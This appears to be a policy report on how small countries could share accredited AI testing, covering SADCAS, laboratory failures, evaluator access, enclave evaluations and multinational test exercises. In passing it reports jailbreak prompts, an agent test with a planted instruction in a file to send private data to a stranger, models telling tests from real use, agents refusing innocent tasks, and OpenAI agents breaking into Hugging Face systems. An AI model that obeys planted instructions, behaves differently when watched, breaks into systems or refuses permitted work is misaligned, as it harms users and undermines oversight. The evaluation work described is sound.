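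The assessors write up their findings, and the laboratory has to correct the faults and show evidence that it has done so. If two markers used different versions of the marking guide, for example, a proper corrective action would include sending both the right version, finding out why the old one was still in circulation, and checking whether any earlier reports need to be withdrawn. The assessors, who have spent days with the staff, then recommend whether to accredit the laboratory, and a separate committee decides.

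A SADCAS certificate is valid for five years, with a visit every year and a full reassessment at least six months before it expires. Accreditation bodies can also carry out assessments outside the normal schedule, and the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) provides for these as well as for disputes over findings. In the year to March 2025, SADCAS withdrew seven accreditations and accredited 46 new facilities.

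Pangolim, an Angolan company that calibrates instruments for the oil industry, needed a year to get its accreditation certificate, which it received in February 2026. The two technical staff with eight weeks to decide on a chatbot therefore need a laboratory that is already accredited.

### Thirteen countries without a body of their own

In the early 2000s, South Africa and Mauritius were the only members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional economic bloc, with national accreditation bodies. A laboratory in Malawi or Seychelles that wanted accreditation had to bring in a foreign accreditation body.

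SADC traces the idea of a shared accreditation body to a group of experts in 1996. The group took about ten years to develop the model and get the region and the international organizations to accept it. The resulting body, SADCAS, was the first in the world to serve several economies. Its legal basis is an article on accreditation in an annex to SADC's trade treaty. According to SADCAS, its founders registered it in Botswana as a non-profit company in 2005, and SADC's ministers approved it as an institution of the community in August 2007. Its first staff started work in 2008, and it opened in October 2009 to serve 13 countries.

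In 2009 SADCAS signed a twinning agreement with SANAS, South Africa's national accreditation body, which trained SADCAS's managers, staff and assessors. SANAS and Norway's accreditation body also helped SADCAS write a management system that met ISO/IEC 17011.

International recognition took another six years. SADCAS applied at the end of 2013, and evaluators from ILAC and its African counterpart, AFRAC, made a trial visit in June 2014. They made 14 findings: two nonconformities, seven concerns and five comments. SADCAS dealt with these, and the full evaluation followed in May 2015. The evaluators watched SADCAS's assessors at work in two testing laboratories, one in Zambia and one in Botswana, and in a calibration laboratory in Botswana. They made nine findings, including one nonconformity. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, paid for the whole evaluation.

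AFRAC recognized SADCAS in October 2015, and ILAC did so in November (SADC, 2015). At first, this recognition covered only testing and calibration. It did not cover medical laboratories, which later made up half of SADCAS's accreditations, until October 2017. An AI scheme would probably also have to operate for some years before it could expect recognition, because evaluators need to observe real assessments.

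SADCAS had accredited 47 facilities in eight countries by November 2015. By the end of October 2024 it had accredited 316, according to SADCAS's *The Pioneer* (2024), in 13 member countries plus Ghana and Burundi. (The Comoros had since joined as the fourteenth country to be served, but had no accredited facility.)

Demand is very uneven. By March 2025 Tanzania had 101 accreditations, while Seychelles, with just over 100,000 people, had four. Visiting four facilities once a year would not justify setting up a national accreditation body, so two officials at Seychelles' bureau of standards act as SADCAS's contact point and promote its services. Angola also had only four accreditations, despite its much larger population. One reason was language, and SADCAS says its ability to work in Portuguese removed a major barrier there.

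SADCAS mainly uses a pool of part-time assessors. In March 2025 it had 23 staff and a register of 54 team leaders, 181 technical assessors and 25 technical experts, which it said was not yet enough for the expected demand. Of an overlapping group of 208 technical assessors, only seven could work in Portuguese and 13 in French. New assessors take a while to prepare. Eighteen laboratory specialists in Namibia took a five-day course in October 2025, with practice exercises and a written exam, and still had to be mentored and observed before they could register.

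The pool also keeps costs down, because travel and subsistence normally make up 45% to 60% of the cost of an accreditation, and an assessor who lives in Windhoek can visit a laboratory there without flying. Travel costs should be lower for AI laboratories, because an assessor can watch a test on a shared screen and read the logs from anywhere.

### Can SADCAS live on its fees?

SADCAS's accounts are less reassuring than the chairman's statement in its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2026), which cites revenue of 42.5 million pula (roughly $3 million) and a net surplus of 276,841 pula as proof of stability.

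SADCAS made exactly zero profit before tax, so the whole surplus is a tax credit. Customers' fees brought in P36.3 million, and grants from governments and others provided the other P6.3 million, about 15% of revenue. Without the grants, SADCAS would have lost about P6.3 million. It seems to count just enough grant money as income each year to cover its costs, which would explain the zero profit.

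SADCAS was also using up grants faster than they arrived. It received P3.0 million in grants during the year but counted P6.0 million of operating grants as income, taking the difference from money received earlier. That reserve fell from P7.1 million to P3.9 million, which would last a little over a year at the same rate. Operations used P1.3 million more cash than they brought in, partly because customers were slow to pay. Unpaid bills rose from P3.8 million to P10.2 million, and SADCAS did not expect to collect P1.2 million of this.

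Accreditation income was 17% below target. Had SADCAS hit the target, it would have earned about P6.7 million more, but it would also have spent more on assessments. If direct costs had grown in proportion, the net gain would have been about P3.8 million, and SADCAS would still have needed about P2.5 million in grants.

The chief executive says that governments are expected to keep supporting SADCAS until it breaks even, and the board has a plan to keep it solvent after 2027. SADCAS can keep operating as long as someone covers about a seventh of its costs. That may be good value, since the year's grants, split equally among 14 countries, come to about $33,000 each, far less than any of them would pay for a body of its own. But a country that joined a similar scheme for AI should budget for a permanent subsidy.

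SADCAS's annual report gives two different figures for the number of accredited facilities on the same date, 336 and 346, and two for the share of assessments done remotely, 33% and 13%.

SADCAS's legal form has also caused problems. The founders meant the Botswanan company to be temporary, but it has lasted 17 years. In March 2026 the chief executive told Botswana's acting trade minister that being a company limited SADCAS's diplomatic recognition and made it hard to secure predictable support from member countries. SADCAS now wants a charter like those of other SADC institutions. A group of countries starting an AI scheme would do well to settle its legal form at the beginning, while ministers are still interested.

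### Maryland General and Immensa

In March 2004 the Baltimore Sun reported that the laboratory of Maryland General Hospital had given several hundred patients invalid results for HIV and hepatitis C over about 14 months, ending in August 2003. Staff had reported the results even though the testing machine indicated that something was wrong with the runs. Some of the invalid results may have been correct, but nobody could tell these patients whether theirs were.

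The laboratory was accredited. The College of American Pathologists, which inspects laboratories and runs proficiency tests, had inspected it without finding the problem. A former employee's complaint revealed it.

Inspectors could easily miss something like this. Suppose staff have overridden a warning in one of every 50 runs, and an inspector picks ten runs at random. The chance that at least one of the ten had an overridden warning is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the inspector picks 50 runs, the chance is still only 64%. Those figures assume that the laboratory has not falsified its records and does not choose which ones the inspector sees. The College later switched to unannounced inspections and required laboratories to display a notice explaining how staff could report concerns to it directly.

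AI laboratories have an advantage here, because a program can search every log for answers that were cut short or settings that someone changed halfway through. An assessor who asks for all the logs can find these problems without relying on luck. But staff can delete a log or leave out a failed run, so a telephone number for worried employees to call would still help.

The second case, in England, was a failure to require accreditation, though it is often described as a failure of accreditation itself. In September and October 2021, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton run by Immensa Health Clinic wrongly told about 39,000 infected people that they did not have the coronavirus. The UK Health Security Agency found that staff had set the threshold between positive and negative results incorrectly. About one in ten of the laboratory's results in that period was wrong. The agency estimated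 from modelling that the errors led to about 55,000 extra infections and just over 20 extra deaths.

Officials at first described the laboratory as properly accredited. UKAS then said that it had never accredited Immensa.

Accreditation might not have prevented the error, because an annual visit could easily have missed a setting that was wrong for only six weeks. But assessors would have asked how the laboratory checked its thresholds before using them, and whether anyone compared its share of positive results with other laboratories'. That comparison would have been the quickest way to notice the error. People in the south-west of England were testing positive at home and then getting negative results from Wolverhampton, and local health teams became suspicious before the laboratory did.

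The same kind of mistake is easy to make when testing a chatbot. If the marking rule accepts any answer that scores above 0.5 for similarity to the right one, and somebody lowers the threshold to 0.3, many wrong answers will pass. A regional laboratory should therefore track failure rates. If similar chatbots usually get about 8% of questions wrong and one week's products all get only 1% wrong, the laboratory should check the settings before accepting the results.

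### Accredited AI testers in late 2026

Singapore accredited its first five AI testing firms on 14 October 2026. They are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The AI Verify Foundation announced the programme in May and runs it. The foundation is a subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that regulates the sector.

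The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria. A firm names the testing services it offers for generative AI applications, and the foundation checks its competence in those services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The foundation also looks at the firm's finances, track record, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation says it will refine the programme as testing practices change.

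IMDA's chief executive stressed that the firms are recognized only for specific competencies, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The foundation also warns that a test covers a defined set of risks at one point in time, so it doesn't cover later changes to the product or problems from connecting it to other systems. It adds that the buyer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

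This is a sensible start, and the pensions chatbot is the kind of product the programme is for. But the foundation is separate from the Singapore Accreditation Council, the national body that belongs to the new worldwide arrangement, according to the council's *SAC Maintains Full Recognition Following Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch*. Foreign regulators should therefore know that the five firms' accreditations do not gain recognition abroad through the council's membership. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. That will help a young industry, but an accreditor that wants its firms to find work may be slower to suspend one.

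A reader has to check which tests an accreditation certificate covers. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat Akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025) confirms that the laboratories of an institute for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in Katowice meet ISO/IEC 17025. The certificate refers to a separate document for the tests covered, and the institute's name does not show that any of them are tests of AI.

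An accreditation scope can be very detailed. Standards Malaysia (2026) issued a software testing laboratory a 20-page schedule, valid until January 2031, that lists the kinds of software, the properties tested (such as security, reliability and usability) and the standard behind each method. So accreditation bodies know how to assess software testers, even though such software lacks metrological traceability, as chatbots do.

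Companies are more likely to advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI, including whether it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. The Singapore Accreditation Council launched its scheme for accrediting the certifiers in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). In Britain, UKAS ran a pilot and gave its first such accreditation to the certification company BSI in November 2025. BSI (2025) mentions fears of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. The worry is reasonable, but BSI has a commercial interest in raising it because it sells accredited certification.

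The local firm could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier and still have a chatbot that gives the wrong retirement age. The certifier would check that the firm had a procedure for dealing with wrong answers, but would not have to ask the chatbot any questions about pensions.

Standards for the tests themselves are less developed. ISO and IEC published general guidance on testing AI-based systems in 2020, before today's chatbots were in wide use. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a new standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says that the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare, and that it builds on IMDA's starter kit. International standards commonly take about three years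 from proposal to publication. A laboratory does not have to wait, because ISO/IEC 17025 also allows methods that the laboratory has developed itself, provided it shows that they work.

### A scope for tests that keep changing

The standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189, changes slowly, which suits blood tests fairly well. Laboratories used the 2012 edition for ten years until ISO published a new one in December 2022, and they then had three years to switch. SADCAS reports that all 159 medical laboratories it had to move to the new edition met the deadline.

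IMDA released its starter kit for testing language model applications in January 2026 and a second kit, for agents, in October. A firm that had shown it was competent to use the first kit would have been nine months into that work when customers started asking about agents.

A laboratory with a fixed scope has to apply to its accreditation body whenever it wants to change a listed method. Suppose the regional laboratory's scope names a set of 500 pension questions and the AI model that judges the answers, and the provider retires that model in June. The laboratory can find a replacement in a week, but if the accreditation body takes three months to approve it, the laboratory must either stop testing until September or issue reports outside its accreditation. The laboratory also has a reason to keep using old questions that developers may have trained on, because its certificate lists them.

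Many accreditation bodies already offer chemical and medical laboratories a flexible scope, which sets limits within which the laboratory may change its methods without asking first. The assessors examine how the laboratory decides that a new method is good enough, and check at later visits that it really followed that procedure. The laboratory keeps a public, up-to-date list of the methods in use. The same scope could be written in three ways:

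| Scope | Wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Accuracy of pension answers, using question set 3 and judge model X, version 2 | Clear, but out of date as soon as the judge changes |
| Flexible | Accuracy of chatbots that answer from official documents, using question sets and judges validated under procedure 7 | The laboratory can change both, but must keep evidence for each change |
| Too broad | Testing of AI systems | The customer learns almost nothing |

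Much then depends on procedure 7, which might require the laboratory to test each new judge on answers that people have already marked, and to accept it only if it catches at least 90% of the wrong ones. Using more wrong answers gives a more precise estimate of the judge's true catch rate. If the judge catches 27 out of 30, the Wilson formula gives a range of about 74% to 97%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range is about 83% to 94%. The insurance office's caseworkers are the obvious people to collect those 100 wrong answers in the national language.

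A flexible scope gives the laboratory more freedom between visits, so its mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. An annual visit is probably too infrequent for a laboratory that changes its methods every two months. The accreditation body could ask for a list of changes each quarter and review the evidence for one or two of them by video. Three rounds of proficiency testing a year would provide another check. SADCAS launched a scheme in October 2024 to also accredit the organizers of such tests, but had received only one application by March 2025.

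The flexibility also needs limits. It should cover changes within a method, such as replacing one judge with another. Searching a model for hidden behaviour is a different kind of work, with no agreed method yet, so a laboratory that wants to offer it should have to apply and let assessors watch.

Few people could assess AI laboratories independently. If a dozen laboratories each had one three-day visit a year from two assessors, the visits would take 72 working days, plus preparation and report writing. Six or seven part-time assessors could do this, and a body like SADCAS could add that many to its pool without much difficulty. But anyone who understands AI testing well enough probably works for one of the laboratories, or for a company whose products the laboratories test. Assessors from another region would have fewer of these ties, and they would seldom need to travel because most of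 the evidence would be in electronic logs.

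## Who controls the models, computers and methods in shared AI testing

Even a dozen accredited AI laboratories would need developers' permission to test many of the most important models. A national measles laboratory that doubts a result can retest the stored blood sample without the vaccine manufacturer's permission. An AI evaluator usually tests a model that belongs to the developer and runs on computers the evaluator doesn't control, so the developer can set conditions on the testing or close the evaluator's account.

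Those conditions can limit what evaluators find out. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees and which lets the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some governments are starting to require more. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits. A country of 400,000 people could pass the same law but would struggle to enforce it against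 an American company.

Models that anyone can download are the exception, because an evaluator can keep a copy that nobody can change or withdraw.

### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

An evaluator with only the public interface asks questions as a customer would. This can prove that a fault exists, but it gives weaker evidence that none does. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 random questions, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of questions.) At that rate, an office that gets 10,000 questions a year would give about 30 dangerous answers. When the chatbot refuses a request, the evaluator also can't tell whether the model is unable to help or a filter blocked the answer.

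With fuller query access, the evaluator still works by asking the model questions, but may be able to keep the model's version fixed, ask many more questions, switch off filters and read the model's raw reasoning. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help somebody cause biological harm, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. These let it estimate what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so in its public report.

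Access to internals lets an evaluator examine the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or its activity while it answers. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need this access because models can increasingly tell tests from real use and adapt their behaviour. For example, Anthropic's figures on test awareness in Mythos 5.2 relied on signs inside the model, which an outsider who could only question the model could not have checked. But deeper access is only useful with good methods, and the best tools in AuditBench did not use it.

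Even with complete access to a finished model, an evaluator cannot see how its behavior developed. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research tested intermediate versions of an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's preferences, 40% of the time, compared with 87% for a late version. An evaluator who saw only the late version would not know that the tendency had grown during training.

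The pensions regulator has more power over the local firm than it might expect, because it can refuse to approve the chatbot until the firm provides its instructions, documents, filters and a test account. The firm only rents the American model, so it can't let anyone see the model's internals, but this hardly matters for a benefits chatbot.

### Testing inside an enclave

If a developer gives evaluators deeper access by handing over its model's weights, a hacker or dishonest employee could steal them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends several layers of protection against this. If evaluators instead send their questions to the developer's servers, they reveal the test to the developer. NIST (2026) keeps its questions secret by having developers volunteer their models for a closed testbed, which works only if the developer trusts NIST with the model.

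In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a method that requires less trust. They used an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The process has four main steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code that will run and on who will receive the results.
2. The enclave loads the code, and the system issues a signed statement of what it has loaded, called an attestation.
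3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The code puts the questions to the model and returns the answers in a form that only the agreed recipient can read.

Agreeing on code is difficult because each side's code may contain trade secrets. The software, PySyft, lets a side hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot reach the network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, knowing that the code can't send the questions out.

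The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The non-profit evaluator AVERI used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either.

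The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent because, according to MINT Research, they could not inspect or restrict all of the code, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The model also had to fit on a single graphics processor. Encryption should add less than 5% to the computing, so most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. A regional laboratory could do that work once for a dozen countries.

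An enclave would let a small country keep its test questions secret and reuse them, which is valuable because nobody else can easily write them. But it helps only if the developer agrees to take part, and it can't prove that customers get the same model that was tested in the enclave.

### Two joint exercises in 2025

After their 2024 pilot, the members of the International Network ran two larger exercises, one on languages and one on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise, in which nine members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

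Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, meant to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests in every language on its own software, Moonshot, and a third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at the institutes then judged the answers too, and their verdicts took precedence. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

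One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, the two models did about 8 and 14 points worse in English than in their best other language.

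The judge often missed harmful help in answers that opened with a warning. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it. Local law also affected whether prompts were useful. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was useless under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there.

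The agent exercise took place in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. In Singapore's tests, one closed and one downloadable model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some requests were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. Still others needed some care, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

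Human annotators passed the closed model on about 46% of tasks on average, and the downloadable one on about 23%. These rates are alarming, but they partly reflect clumsiness, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or, on tasks that needed care, if it could not use the tools. Agents did not complete about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Small differences between languages mean little, because with 156 tasks a pass rate of 46% has a standard error of four percentage points.

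For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office each tested two downloadable models on two public sets of hacking problems. They began with the same settings and then divided the variations among themselves. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

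### How reliable automated scoring was in each language

In the fraud and leakage tests, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators much more often than the single judge in the language exercise had. One disagreed on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%.

| Language | Disagreement in the language exercise | Disagreement in the agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Lower than in the worst three languages |
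| Telugu | 15.0% | Among the worst three in most categories |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Lower, with judges stricter than people |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Lower than in the worst three |
| French | 8.3% | Lower than in the worst three |
| Korean | 6.7% | Lower than in the worst three |
| English | 5% or less | Lower than in the worst three |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Among the worst three in most categories |
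| Cantonese, Malay | 5% or less | Not tested |
| Hindi | Not tested | Among the worst three in most categories |

Kiswahili went from one of the best languages for automated scoring to one of the worst. A regulator therefore can't look up whether AI judges work in its language, because the answer also depends on the task and the judge. The low disagreement figure for Cantonese also makes automated scoring look more reliable than it is, because Canada translated only 148 prompts and included no jailbreaks, the type of prompt that caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

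After feedback on the language exercise, the organizers of the agent exercise kept the automated judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that the verdicts would not influence annotators. Some of the agreement in the language exercise may therefore have come from annotators deferring to the automated judges.

The judges' mistakes mostly favoured the models. In the worst case, if a judge disagreed with people on 23% of tasks and was too lenient each time, a model that people passed on 46% of tasks would appear to pass 69%. NAAIMES also warns that evaluators who automate their scoring may drift towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. Checking whether pensioners understand an answer is probably harder to automate than checking whether it contains the right age.

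### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Kenya wrote ten new tasks for the agent exercise, on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Singapore ran them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan and colleagues ask whether contributing to a test in this way gives a country any control over it. They break the question down into four dimensions:

- Power has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access.
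- Access concerns the terms on which evaluators can use these resources, and for how long.
- Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence is the ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue, without needing anyone else's approval.

Adan and colleagues applied these to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 sources. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They classed four projects as "extractive collaboration", in which outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In one of these, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but all the computing and analysis took place in Spain. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive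 hardware was not the obstacle to doing this work in Africa.

They classed five as "dependent innovation", in which Africans led the design but did not control the infrastructure. For example, the research community Masakhane translated two tests into six African languages for a benchmark called Uhura. It then ran the tests through the online services of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly on free credits from OpenAI. Either company could have ended Masakhane's access.

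The other three had "constrained independence", meaning they controlled the design and at least some of the infrastructure but had limited resources. Only two of the twelve projects had a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of grant-funded graphics-processor time. A group of South African universities used their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

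No project with design authority alone got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, since their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. The result is therefore weaker evidence for controlling infrastructure than it seems. The coding is also debatable. Under their rule, free credits from a provider count as partial control of infrastructure, yet they code three projects that used such credits, including Uhura, as having none. If coded as having partial control, those three would arguably belong in the "constrained independence" group.

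They also coded 29 roles that the ten members of the International Network played in its three joint exercises, to check whether the pattern was limited to Africa. The documents do not show what the institute did in seven of these roles, all in the 2024 pilot, so the table covers the other 22.

| Institute | Documented roles | Times it led | Times it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
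| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea and the EU (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada and Kenya (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The institute also ran models in all eight leading roles, but in only five of the other 14. One of the eight is doubtful because Adan and colleagues code Japan as a co-leader of the language exercise, whereas Vij and colleagues describe Singapore as leading it.

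Canada's place beside Kenya suggests that money does not explain the difference. Canada translated, annotated and analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running models in either 2025 exercise. Its institute, with an allocation of $36.5 million, could surely have run a downloadable model, so it may have chosen to specialize. Kenya may have chosen its role too, but Adan and colleagues worked only from documents and cannot tell whether either country chose its role or was limited to it. Some work listed as "not documented" may still have happened, since reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than anyone else's. The researchers plan to interview participants, which could settle some of these questions.

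They also point out that automated scoring in the agent exercise was worst for the languages of people with the least control over it. But the language exercise is evidence against a general rule, because its judge did worst in Japanese, the language of a supposed co-leader, and fairly well in Kiswahili.

### AEF-1 and the shared facility

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators need at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to the model's internals, along with enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests. They must also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, lists further conditions on conflicts of interest, transparency and sensitive information. It lets developers check its reports for confidential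 business information before publication, but does not let them remove unfavourable results.

The standard mainly protects an evaluator from the company whose product it tests. A small jurisdiction that sends its tests to a shared facility also needs some protection from the facility. The table applies the same conditions to both relationships, using the pensions chatbot as the example.

| Condition | Between the facility and the chatbot firm | Between the regulator and the facility |
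|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | The facility can test the whole product, in a fixed version, as often as it needs to | The regulator can read transcripts and ask for further tests |
| Conflicts of interest | No payment depends on the result | The facility discloses its other clients and funders |
| Control of the analysis | The firm may correct facts but not findings | The insurance office decides what counts as a right answer |
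| Transparent methods | The report gives the version, settings and scores | The regulator gets the code and logs, so that someone else can repeat the test |
| Sensitive information | The facility keeps trade secrets out of the public report | The regulator sees the full report and can keep its questions private |

An arrangement could meet every condition in the middle column and still leave the regulator with a two-page summary that it cannot check. Even those conditions are a high standard. Adan and colleagues were able to compare eight evaluations with an African evaluator against AEF-1, and none documented all the minimum conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

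### Is a small country better off depending on others?

Pooling is easy to justify for a country of 400,000 people, because without a shared test it would often have no test. Such a country could not have organized the agent exercise. Kenya got human-checked Kiswahili results for two models in each exercise, with other languages for comparison, and there is no record that it had to run anything. Similarly, a measles laboratory is hardly worse off because a laboratory in Japan can sequence viruses that it can't.

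Adan and colleagues argue that access without control can leave a country just as dependent as before, though they do not oppose collaboration. Kenyan researchers contributed local knowledge, but others decided how to score the results, and no document gives Kenya a right to repeat the tests. If a country only translates and marks, its staff may never learn to recognize a badly designed test. The country is also exposed to anyone who can put pressure on the facility.

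Much depends on whether the country could notice and act on a wrong result. If the facility's judge passes answers that would mislead a widow, the insurance office's caseworkers can catch this by reading a sample, without computers of their own. Dependence on someone else's computers is therefore tolerable as long as the country can move its tests elsewhere. If outsiders also decide what counts as a mistake, the country has lost the part of the work it does best, and more computing power would not restore it.

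### Testing four remedies

Adan and colleagues propose that joint exercises give every participant direct access to models and computing, instead of routing everything through the leader. The 2025 exercises show that this can work, at least with downloadable models. When France ran its own variation, it noticed that the judge was instructed to identify the type of risk in each task, which was unnecessary because the organizers already knew it. France wrote a simpler prompt and tried it on a complete run. South Korea tested whether the randomness setting affected safety and found no significant difference.

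For the chatbot, the regulator could have direct access through a login in its own name, with enough credit for a few thousand questions. This would cost little, but finding time for two technical staff to use it would be harder. They could repeat perhaps 50 of the facility's questions after each major update, enough to notice a large change. Direct access to an unreleased frontier model is much less likely, because each additional country with access increases the risk of a leak.

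They also propose that each participant lead at least one part of the exercise, including the scoring. This would have given Kenya more say over its fraud tasks, but ten tasks are too few to support a conclusion. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten tasks and 5 with 100. A small country would need help to write 100 good tasks, and if a dozen countries each used their own scoring system, nobody could compare the results. It would be better for all of them to use a common core of questions and for each to lead on one subject. The country with the pensions chatbot could lead on social benefits, and its neighbours could adapt its questions to their own laws.

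The right to rerun a test is cheaper and probably more useful. In the language exercise, the members published the prompts and named both models, which anyone can download, so Kenya could repeat much of that exercise without asking anyone if it had a suitable computer. In the agent exercise, the members did not name the models, one of which was closed, so an outsider could not repeat the test. A country that joins a shared facility should ask for the questions, code, settings, model version and logs of every test done for it. It should also have permission to give them to another evaluator.

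A right to publish is more complicated because a country that publishes its test might reveal questions that others want to reuse. It could publish its findings and a few example questions, and keep the rest private. ISED advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. That explanation would matter if the country's published result disagreed with the facility's, since a chatbot can be good enough for one country's pensioners but not for another's. The enclave pilot produced no public score for Gemini, and AVERI's findings went to Google in confidence. A regulator that relied on a test like that would need a contract, agreed before the test began, that gave it the right to see the results.

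The remaining remedy is to replace short projects with multi-year terms. All twelve African projects depended on temporary resources, such as grants or credits. Kenya's AI institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record that it has its own dedicated computers. The chatbot firm will keep updating its product, so a facility available only until March is not much use to the regulator. But a long contract can trap a country with a facility that has become slow or careless. Three years with six months' notice on either side might be a reasonable compromise. The country should be able to take its questions, marked answers and logs when it leaves, so that another laboratory could take over without starting again.

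## How a shared test result can support a national decision

A laboratory may have every right to test a product, but only a public authority with legal powers can take it off the market, and that authority must give reasons that will stand up in court. Before a small authority can act on a shared test, someone must decide who may order the test, who can make the company hand over the product, who may see the company's trade secrets, and who defends the findings if the company sues.

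The European Union has gone furthest in answering these questions, because its members share product rules but enforce them nationally. Its main law on enforcement, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), assigns most of the work to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale follow the rules.

### What the authority can do and the laboratory can't

| Step | Who has the power | Main conditions |
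|---|---|---|
| Ordering a test from a shared EU laboratory | A national authority, the authorities' joint network or the European Commission | A citizen or company can complain, but can't order a test |
| Getting the product | The national authority | It can demand documents, data and embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, and buy samples under a false identity |
| Handling confidential results | The national authority | It must protect trade secrets, but publish what users need to know to protect themselves |
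| Deciding | The national authority | It must state the exact grounds and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond first |

The laboratory gets none of these powers. If a company refuses to open its product, the authority has to force it to, and some countries require the authority to ask a court first.

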